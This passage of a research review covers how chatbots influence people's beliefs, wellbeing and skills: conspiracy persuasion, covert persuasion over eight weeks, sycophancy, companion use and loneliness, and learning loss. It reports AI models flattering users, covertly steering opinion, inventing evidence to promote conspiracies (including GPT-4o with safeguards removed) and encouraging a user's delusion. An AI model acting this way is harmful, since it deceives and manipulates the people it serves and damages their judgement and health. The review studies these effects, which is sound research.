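The same team later repeated the experiment with newer models in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), testing 2,193 people and changing one feature at a time to see what the effect depended on. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points in one study and 14.6 in the other, where a control conversation reduced it by 1.4. It worked about as well when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, and when they presented the exchange as a debate. A single written message had most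 of the effect of a whole conversation. The effect shrank to 3.8 points only when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning.

These results suggest that people were mostly responding to the evidence they read. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports another experiment, in which it made no difference whether participants thought a human or an AI had written the messages. But when Costello and colleagues pooled three of their experiments, they found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, though people with low trust also changed their minds.

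Most believers became less sure without switching sides. In the second of the new studies, 23% of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it. People who called their theory very important to their understanding of the world also became less sure, by about 8 points across the versions that used evidence. This is the closest these experiments come to showing a deep change, but it is still a change in what people believe happened. Someone might stop believing that the government staged an attack and remain just as suspicious of governments.

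AI can strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans, using theories that each participant was unsure about. In the first of four studies, they used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. When it argued against a theory, belief fell by 12.1 points. When it argued for one, belief rose by 13.6 points, and people rated its arguments more highly than those against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by nearly as much.

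One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant raised the estimate to 99%, then lowered it to 10% when a second conversation corrected the false claims. Corrections worked for most people, and on average they left belief lower than it had been at the start. In ordinary life, though, nobody arranges a second conversation to correct false claims from the first.

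When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as effective at debunking them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. People's own ability to judge evidence protected them much less, because they changed their minds in response to reasons but couldn't tell whether those reasons were true.

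### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In all these experiments, researchers paid the participants to sit through an argument. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Paying for the conversation guarantees the first step, whereas a company that wanted to steer its users in secret would have to wait for them to bring up the subject.

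For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Everyone first used the chatbot for four weeks to get comfortable with it. For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every citizen. It could do so only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single open argument about basic income at the end.

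Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers differ. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point change was too small to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot rarely argued about basic income. The topic came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though participants had to hold ten a week to get paid. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had heard nothing about it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested financial topics on the home page, but 40% still never encountered the argument. Those who did usually got a few dozen words in the middle of a conversation about something else. In a separate test, the same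 two models had large effects when they argued openly about basic income, so the chatbot wasn't simply bad at arguing.

So "eight weeks of persuasion" involved much less persuasion than it sounds. On average, participants had about three conversations that mentioned basic income if the chatbot was arguing for it, and about two if it was arguing against. The study is good evidence that a company would struggle to shift opinion on one policy by slipping remarks into ordinary chats. It is much weaker evidence about a person who talks with an AI every evening about her marriage, her faith and what she should do with her life, because the AI would almost always have a chance to influence her.

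However, more openings alone might not make the argument more persuasive. People whose earlier chats had suggested many openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but they were no more persuaded. The weekly surveys also showed no clear increase in the effect over time. The researchers dropped a planned follow-up because the first effect was so small, so they did not measure how long it lasted.

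The long-term result depends heavily on how quickly people return to their earlier views. If the same campaign ran for ten years, or 65 periods of eight weeks, and nothing wore off, the shifts would add up to 65 × 0.034, or about 2.2 standard deviations. If only 70% of the effect survived each eight weeks, which is roughly the rate that would leave 14% after ten months, as in the contest with the debaters, the total would level off at 0.034 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 0.11. That is less than a third of the effect of one open conversation. These calculations are only illustrative, but the second is probably closer to the truth for a topic that people rarely think about. A belief that someone acts on every day might fade much more slowly.

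Another part of the study fell between the two extremes. During the first month, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly favoured it for half of them. Those users' views of social media became more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The hidden slant had much more effect when people discussed the subject at length, as they do when they ask for advice.

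Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid secret persuasion, because users found the secretly arguing chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that outside auditors could detect secret persuasion by comparing a chatbot's answers over time. Both protections work best against an AI that pushes people towards opinions they don't hold.

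### Agreeing with the user

A chatbot that tells people they are right has the opposite commercial effect. This tendency to agree with and flatter users, called sycophancy, can arise without any plan to influence anyone, because developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and people like agreement.

Myra Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of AI flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering AI or a more critical one.

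People who talked with the flattering AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. Users became slightly less loyal when an AI secretly argued politics with them but more loyal when it flattered them, which gives a company a reason to keep the flattery.

This comes closer to values than anything in the political experiments, because it concerns what people think they owe each other. But a woman who decides not to apologise to her sister may value the relationship as much as before and believe that her sister started the quarrel. The change would go deeper if the AI took her side in every quarrel for years and she stopped expecting to be at fault. The experiments measured reactions to short exchanges, so they can't show whether that happens.

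Sycophancy also complicates the worry that superior minds will make us think like them. A flattering AI makes its user more confident in opinions she already has. She wouldn't feel that anything foreign had entered her thinking, and in a sense nothing would have. But she would lose the disagreements with other people that might have led her to change her mind.

Memory could strengthen this, since an AI that remembers its user can better predict what she would like to hear. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Some models drew on earlier conversations or on a survey about the user, and people with these personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from the rest. Five days is too short to reveal much about someone's character, but trials of AI companions have followed people for longer.

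### Borrowed words and borrowed opinions

AI can also influence people while they write. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo worried about tools that supply words so smoothly that the writer takes them as her own. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had already tested something similar in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest sentences in favour, and others had one that tended to suggest sentences against.

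The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Nobody had argued with these writers. They may have changed their minds because they had just made the case themselves, as people sometimes come to believe a speech they have rehearsed. But the survey came straight after the writing, and many people have no firm view on social media, so the result doesn't show that an assistant's suggestions could change a strongly held belief such as religious faith.

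If millions of people use the same few assistants, their writing could also become more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one trained on human feedback. Only the feedback-trained model made different writers' essays more similar. The similarity came mainly from the model's text, while the parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so similar essays are weak evidence that their writers think more alike.

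AI suggestions can remove cultural detail from writing, and this can matter even if the writer's own memories don't change. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people from India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards American ways of writing. Someone who lets a suggestion replace her account of a festival still remembers the festival, but a child who learns about festivals mainly from such accounts would learn less about them.

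AI's language also seems to be spreading to speech. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) analysed about 280,000 academic talks and presentations on YouTube. After ChatGPT appeared, speakers began to use words typical of it, such as "delve", more often than earlier trends would predict. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues. Either way, this is a change in vocabulary, which can happen without a change in opinion.

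### Delusions

The most alarming reports describe people who lose touch with reality while talking with a chatbot. A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, and doctors have since described patients who seem to fit that description.

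*"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), by Joseph Pierre and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the chat logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the idea and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic drugs. Three months later, after she had stopped taking them and resumed her prescribed stimulants and long sessions with chatbots, the psychosis returned.

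The chat logs make this case stronger evidence than most anecdotes, because they record what the chatbot wrote as her beliefs developed. But she was also taking stimulants and short of sleep, and either can contribute to psychosis. The case therefore shows that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but not that she would have stayed well without using one.

We can't work out from case reports how often chatbots cause or worsen psychosis or mania, because doctors publish the striking cases and never see the users who are fine. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time, that would be around 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill or made worse.

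To estimate the effect of chatbot use on delusions, researchers would have to follow similar people who use chatbots to different degrees and see who develops delusions. The results would still be hard to interpret, because early psychosis may itself cause someone to stay up all night talking with a chatbot. Even without an estimate, doctors can ask patients what a chatbot has been telling them.

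## What happens to people who keep AI companions for weeks or months?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Apps made for this purpose include Replika, which gives each user a companion to name and get to know, and Character.AI, which offers many characters, including fictional heroes, therapists and romantic partners. Many people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT in the same way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 2,028 British adults surveyed, a third had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day.

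Estimates of how many young people use AI companions vary widely, perhaps partly because surveys differ in what they count as a companion. Gallup found in November 2026 that 33% of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 had used AI as one. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of up to 70% among American teenagers.

Some studies have found that people who use companions are lonelier than people who don't. The same pattern would appear if lonely people were more likely to try companions, even if companions had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of the lonely people use a companion but only a tenth of the others do. If the companions had no effect, 100 of the 180 users would be lonely, or 56%, compared with 100 of the 820 non-users, or 12%. If the companions stopped 20 of the lonely users from being lonely, 44% of users would still be lonely, and a survey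 would still make the companions look harmful. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who talks with a companion.

### Trials that assign people a companion

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 people and had about half of them chat with Replika for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The rest played word games such as Wordle, so both groups spent the time typing alone on a device. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 finished the study.

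The two groups did not differ measurably in loneliness or in social health, a score for how content people are with their friends, family and community. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company or someone to talk to, but this difference had disappeared by day 21.

People who began the trial wanting company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way were more likely to say it had helped their relationships. But they were no more likely to score well on social health. Perhaps the benefit was too small to measure, or perhaps people who came to like the chatbot credited it with improvements that would have happened anyway.

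A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect. With 155 people in two equal groups, the usual formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, which would be a large change in loneliness after three weeks of ten-minute chats. The result is still good evidence against a very large effect in either direction.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on how lonely, sociable or dependent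 people became.

The more worrying result from this trial, and the one people often repeat, is that participants who talked with ChatGPT for much longer than the required minimum of five minutes a day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot. They chose to talk for longer, so this part of the study has the same weakness as a survey. A student who has just lost her boyfriend, for example, may talk with ChatGPT for two hours a night because she is miserable. The associations were also small, and everybody in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without it.

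### Relief tonight, loneliness next month

Other experiments have found that companions relieve loneliness, at least briefly. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), talking with a companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking with another person. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the conversations lasted 15 minutes, and a friendly, empathetic chatbot helped most. A helpful but unemotional one helped a little, and a useless one didn't help at all. People who talked with the friendly version every day for a week also felt better.

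The relief does not seem to build up over longer periods. In a trial led by the University of British Columbia (UBC), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. A fellow student can also become someone to have lunch with, which matters a lot in the first term.

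The largest trial had the most discouraging results. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The people who talked with AI became lonelier, more depressed, less satisfied with their lives and more likely to eat dinner alone. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the trial had 12,365 participants, and that those in the AI group enjoyed the conversations but spent less time in person with friends and family. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking with AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or keep people brooding, and leave them slightly less inclined to go out or call someone.

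These results contradict each other less than they seem to. Someone can feel better after each conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month if the conversations replace evenings with friends. The trials also differed in size. With 12,365 people, Fréget and colleagues could detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, roughly a ninth of the smallest difference Guingrich and Graziano could reliably detect. The same small harm could therefore have occurred in both trials and shown up in only the larger one.

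The comparison groups also differed. Guingrich and Graziano gave everyone a solitary daily task, whereas the French control group had no task at all. Some of the harm in the French study might therefore come from having to dwell on one's personal life every day. A control group there that wrote about their problems without AI would have helped to settle this.

We also can't learn much from a trial of this kind about people who badly want a companion. Most participants talk with one because a researcher asked them to, and someone with plenty of friends has more to lose by it than a housebound widower. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. A pilot is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because people may also improve for other reasons, but it is a reason to be careful about applying the French result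 to everybody.

### Taking the AI away

Researchers can also study AI's effects by asking regular users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The control group's one-day break made it less obvious which result the researchers expected. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and participants could earn $40 a week for staying off them.

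People who stopped using AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the control group and met more people in person. The daily gap in socialising between the two groups widened over the two weeks. Those who stopped did not spend less time working. Two weeks after the break, when they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their general mood did not improve.

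Hardly any of these people used ChatGPT as a friend. Most (84%) used it mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said afterwards that they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT as they normally would. Asking each other for help also gives people a reason to talk.

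The effect is small, and there are reasons for caution. The trial included only people willing to give up AI for money, so it left out those who felt they couldn't do without it. About 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the long-break group, and participants knew how long their break was. In the long-break group, 42% of written comments described little or no change in their social lives. Still, the finding that people who gave up AI saw more of other people is consistent with the French trial, in which people who added AI conversations saw less of their friends.

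In a third large trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. Those with a flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, but they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives.

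In a related experiment by the same team, people who had just talked with the flattering AI expected that making a friend or relative understand the same problem would take more effort. They were probably right, since a friend or relative may be tired or may think they were in the wrong. If people come to compare their friends with an AI that always has time for them, a companion could weaken their friendships even before it reduces the time they spend with friends.

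### Following people for a year

None of these trials lasted longer than about a month. To learn what happens over a year, researchers have had to follow people who chose how much to use AI. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. The repeated surveys let them check whether a rise in chatbot use tended to come before a rise in loneliness, or the other way round.

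The answer depended on the measure of loneliness. When the measure was a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to be lonelier later. When it was a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Both could be true. Somebody who feels cut off might turn to a chatbot and then feel a little more isolated, even though her friendships have barely changed. But a bad week can also easily sway someone's answer to a single question. Folk and Dunn urge caution because they were exploring the data rather than testing a prediction made in advance.

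Knowing whether chatbot use or loneliness rose first doesn't fully establish whether one caused the other. Suppose a man whose marriage is failing starts talking with a chatbot at night in March, and by June his wife has left and he is much lonelier. The surveys would show that his chatbot use rose before his loneliness did, although the failing marriage caused both.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and to confide in it more and use it more for companionship. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this link to spending less time with other people in person.

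Their estimate is the product of two associations. People who used companions one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and one standard deviation less time with others went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.02 standard deviations, a very small difference in well-being.

It is also uncertain whether companion use leads people to see others less and feel worse, or the other way round. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with that year's companion use and well-being. If a woman's closest friends move abroad, she will see fewer people, be less happy and have more free evenings for Character.AI. The figures would look the same as if using Character.AI had caused the other two changes. Companion use in the first survey had no significant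 direct link with well-being a year later, although we might have expected one if companions did serious and lasting harm.

Participants who dropped out could have biased the results in either direction. Most of them had left the recruitment website, but the heaviest users and the happiest people were also less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but no correction can show what happened to someone who used Character.AI for six hours a day and then stopped answering surveys.

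Most of the same researchers also surveyed Character.AI users about what they tell their companions, in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. People who used the app for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily or told it a lot about themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) stresses that the problem concerned users with limited social networks who went to companions for emotional support.

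This result is surprising at first, because confiding in a friend usually brings people closer and makes them feel better. One explanation is that a companion can't respond to a confidence as a friend would, for example by remembering it months later or admitting to something similar. Another is that unhappy people have more to confide. Someone whose father is dying will disclose more and feel worse than someone asking for film recommendations, regardless of how good the chatbot is. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to randomly assign some people to confide in a companion. The French trial did something close to this, and its results give the first explanation some support.

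### Attachment or addiction?

People who talk with a companion every day often say they would miss it. That could be a symptom of addiction, but people also miss their friends. Psychologists define "attachment" as a bond with a particular individual whom someone turns to for comfort and dislikes being parted from. Most attachments are good for people. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) lists what researchers look for in a behavioural addiction. The person is preoccupied with the activity, feels distress without it, needs more and more of it and can't control the time spent on it. Their work or relationships suffer, they lose interest in other things, and they use the activity to escape a bad mood.

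That list does not include spending hours with a companion. A man who talks with Replika for two hours every evening but still sees his friends, sleeps well and could go a week without it is less of a concern than one who talks with it for 40 minutes when he should be collecting his daughter from school.

The trial with word games offers some reassurance about addiction. In a follow-up survey four weeks after it ended, 22% of respondents in the Replika group had kept chatting with the companion, while 62% of the other group had kept playing the games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that this complicates the idea that companions are inherently addictive. But Wordle is a demanding comparison, since it gives millions of people a reason to come back every morning. And most people who try alcohol don't become addicted to it, so the average participant may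 be a poor guide to the few most at risk.

Kirk and colleagues looked for an early sign of addiction, which is that people go on wanting something while liking it less. They took an open AI model, Llama 3.1, and made it more or less eager for a relationship by changing its internal activity:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's ordinary activity at some point in its processing, v is a pattern that pushes it towards behaviour such as joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user, and λ sets how much of v to add. The model was cold and formal at λ = −1 and warmest at λ = +1. The 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

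In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over the weeks, people grew sadder about ending the conversations and felt less understood, and both changes were larger with the warm versions. The warm versions also made people keener to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to people's mental or social health.

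This combination is worrying, but it falls well short of addiction. The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people often feel sad when something they only moderately enjoyed, such as a holiday or a job, comes to an end. Liking also fades in friendships and marriages that turn out well. Kirk and colleagues reply that good human relationships deepen as the excitement wears off, whereas the relationships with the chatbot became shallower. But four weeks of short, paid conversations may be too little time for a relationship to deepen, even between people.

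People liked the moderately warm versions of the model best and grew most attached to them. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 behaved as if λ were 0.28, so ordinary chatbots already lean towards seeking a relationship. A company that judges its chatbot by users' first impressions will tend to make it warmer than those users would want after a month.

In 2024 Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes every day for five weeks. They became more attached to it but no more dependent. A year later, Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 people from that trial, including some from its comparison group, and found few signs of problematic use. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. Those who had said a year earlier that they used AI for company or to escape their problems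 scored about half a point higher than those who hadn't, and what people used AI for mattered more than how often they used it.

That last finding is plausible, but the way Suh and colleagues measured it makes it look stronger than it is. They asked in the same survey whether people used AI to manage their feelings and whether their use was problematic. The original scale for problematic use counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety as one of the signs, so some overlap between the answers was inevitable. They also left out two of the scale's questions, about feeling anxious without the chatbot and about trying and failing to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey had similar ones. Both experiences are central to what most people mean by addiction.

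The researchers measured problematic use only once, so they can't tell whether it grew over the year or was there from the start. People who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition than those who stayed. The low scores are good news about the people who stayed, but only three of those people were under 26, so we can learn almost nothing about teenagers from them.

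The evidence for attachment is much stronger than the evidence for addiction. Several trials found that people become fonder of a chatbot or sorrier to leave it, and none showed that ordinary users lose control. A small group may still do so. If one user in 200 became addicted, a trial of 150 people would probably include one of them or none, and anyone it did include might well drop out.

### When Replika changed

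In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop using Italians' personal data, partly because of the risks to children. Around the same time, Luka, which makes the app, stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role play. Many users who had paid for a romantic partner found that it now changed the subject or turned them down, and some said it had become cold in other ways too. On Reddit, users wrote that their companions had been "lobotomised", and moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services.

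Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users who felt their companion was no longer the same individual were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version than of the old. In further studies, users reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing other products they owned.

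We can't tell from the forum posts how common the grief was, because users who weren't much bothered had little reason to write. But the posts help show what kind of bond the people who wrote them had. Someone who craves nicotine will usually accept another brand of cigarette, but many Replika users wanted the particular companion they had lost, as people do when somebody dies. They didn't want another companion, or even one with the same name and face but a different manner.

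Replika's users could grieve even if it had no feelings and they knew that, because they had lost a routine, a confidant and part of their love lives overnight. Some had also lost the only listener they had told about a divorce or an illness. Telling them that nothing had happened would be unkind, but the strength of their grief isn't evidence that the companion had been good for them, since people also grieve for partners who made them miserable.

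Rita Leggett lost her brain implant because its maker ran out of money. Luka, by contrast, was still in business and changed its companions on purpose, as chatbot makers do whenever they update a model. In late March 2023, after weeks of protest, Luka let users return to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before February.

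## Do people who rely on AI lose skill and judgement?

People who rely on AI for study or work could lose some of their own ability, and may find out only when the AI is unavailable. Psychologists use the term **cognitive offloading** for letting a tool do mental work. For example, if you write a shopping list, you don't have to remember what to buy, but you may struggle if you leave the list at home.

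Relying on AI can cause three kinds of harm, and each needs different evidence. **Deskilling** happens when an expert stops practising and gets worse. **Never-skilling**, a newer term explained in The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, happens when a novice never becomes good at the task. **Over-reliance** means accepting a tool's wrong answers. For example, a pharmacist who can still calculate doses correctly might dispense a dangerous one because the software suggested it.

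### Learning mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on learning, which tested nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

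Some classrooms practised with only their books and notes. Others had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. A third group had a tutor version, which had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The estimates in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, imply roughly these average scores:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
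|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor chatbot | 65% | 32% |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the book group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. They didn't think they had learned less, so they had no reason to study differently. Students with the tutor version wrongly thought it had improved their exam performance.

The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment shows that students learned less from a study session. It doesn't show that they became worse at mathematics, or how much they would have remembered a month later.

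Records from ordinary schoolwork suggest a similar problem on a much larger scale. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes how Sina Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed millions of student interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are much harder to give to one. By late 2025, high school students were spending 31% less time on word problems than before ChatGPT, but about the same time on graphing problems.

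Many colleges let new students practise on ALEKS and then retake a placement test. Before ChatGPT was released, students who did this got about 80% of the word problems right on supervised tests. Later students got about 60%, while graphing scores held up. If the pandemic or weaker schooling had caused the drop, graphing scores should have fallen too. The researchers inferred AI use from this pattern because they couldn't observe it directly, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

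### Accepting wrong answers

The Turkish experiment also offers evidence about over-reliance, because the ordinary chatbot was often wrong. When Bastani and colleagues gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, using the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly 51% of the time.

They then estimated how its mistakes affected the students' practice scores. For a problem that the chatbot always got right, having it raised scores by 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a problem on which its reasoning was always wrong, the estimated effect was

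0.362 − 0.448 = −0.086

so students with the chatbot would score about nine percentage points lower than students who had only books. The book group worked on the same problems, so their difficulty can't easily explain the gap. Many students seem to have trusted the chatbot when they would have done better without it. Nobody planted the errors deliberately, though, and an experiment that did so could measure more precisely how often people accept them.

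The problem extends beyond teenagers. Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2024 synthesis of 106 experiments and conclude that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would do alone. They think such teams fail mainly because people automatically accept the AI's output. Most of those experiments used much simpler systems than today's chatbots, so the size of the effect may have changed.

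Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, which removes most of this danger for the students. For harder work, greater accuracy could make the remaining mistakes more difficult to catch, because someone who has seen an AI get 500 contracts right has little reason to read the next one closely.

The chatbot's reasoning errors on a practice problem made little difference to how students did on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the students did worse on the exam mainly because they had asked for solutions instead of working them out. Greater accuracy alone may do little to help people learn, because a superior machine mind that never made mistakes would be just as easy to copy from.

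### Programmers learning something new

Adults with a professional reason to learn show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for the programming language Python. Anthropic, the researchers' employer, describes the trial in detail. The 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, used Python regularly but had never used Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code whenever they asked. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features, then took a quiz without AI.

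The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. They saved so little time partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, which means finding out why code doesn't work. The hand-coding group had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. Debugging is also the skill people need most when they check code an AI wrote.

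Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Another four, who kept asking it to fix or check their code, averaged 24% and were also slow. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65%, about the same as the people without AI, and were faster than everyone except those who left all the coding to the assistant. Two people had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%.

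These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener learners to begin with. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so we don't know whether the programmers would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work. The evidence for the overall difference between the two halves is stronger. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want that result.

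In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), working engineers said they read documentation and broke problems into parts less often when using AI. That could be a loss, or they may no longer need to do these things as often. The researchers say they don't know whether breaking a problem down is an important skill for someone directing an AI.

It is also unclear how widely these results apply to people who work with AI. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that companies' usage records show what people produce with AI, but not what they could do without it. Controlled studies test people without AI, but cover few people and few settings. Fan proposes linking the two by varying whether consenting users get answers, hints or feedback from their AI, and testing what they can do without it.

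### Doctors after AI assistance

The students and junior programmers were learning something new. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies whether experts lose a skill they already have. It looks at doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

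Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021. It turned on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for 28 years on average.

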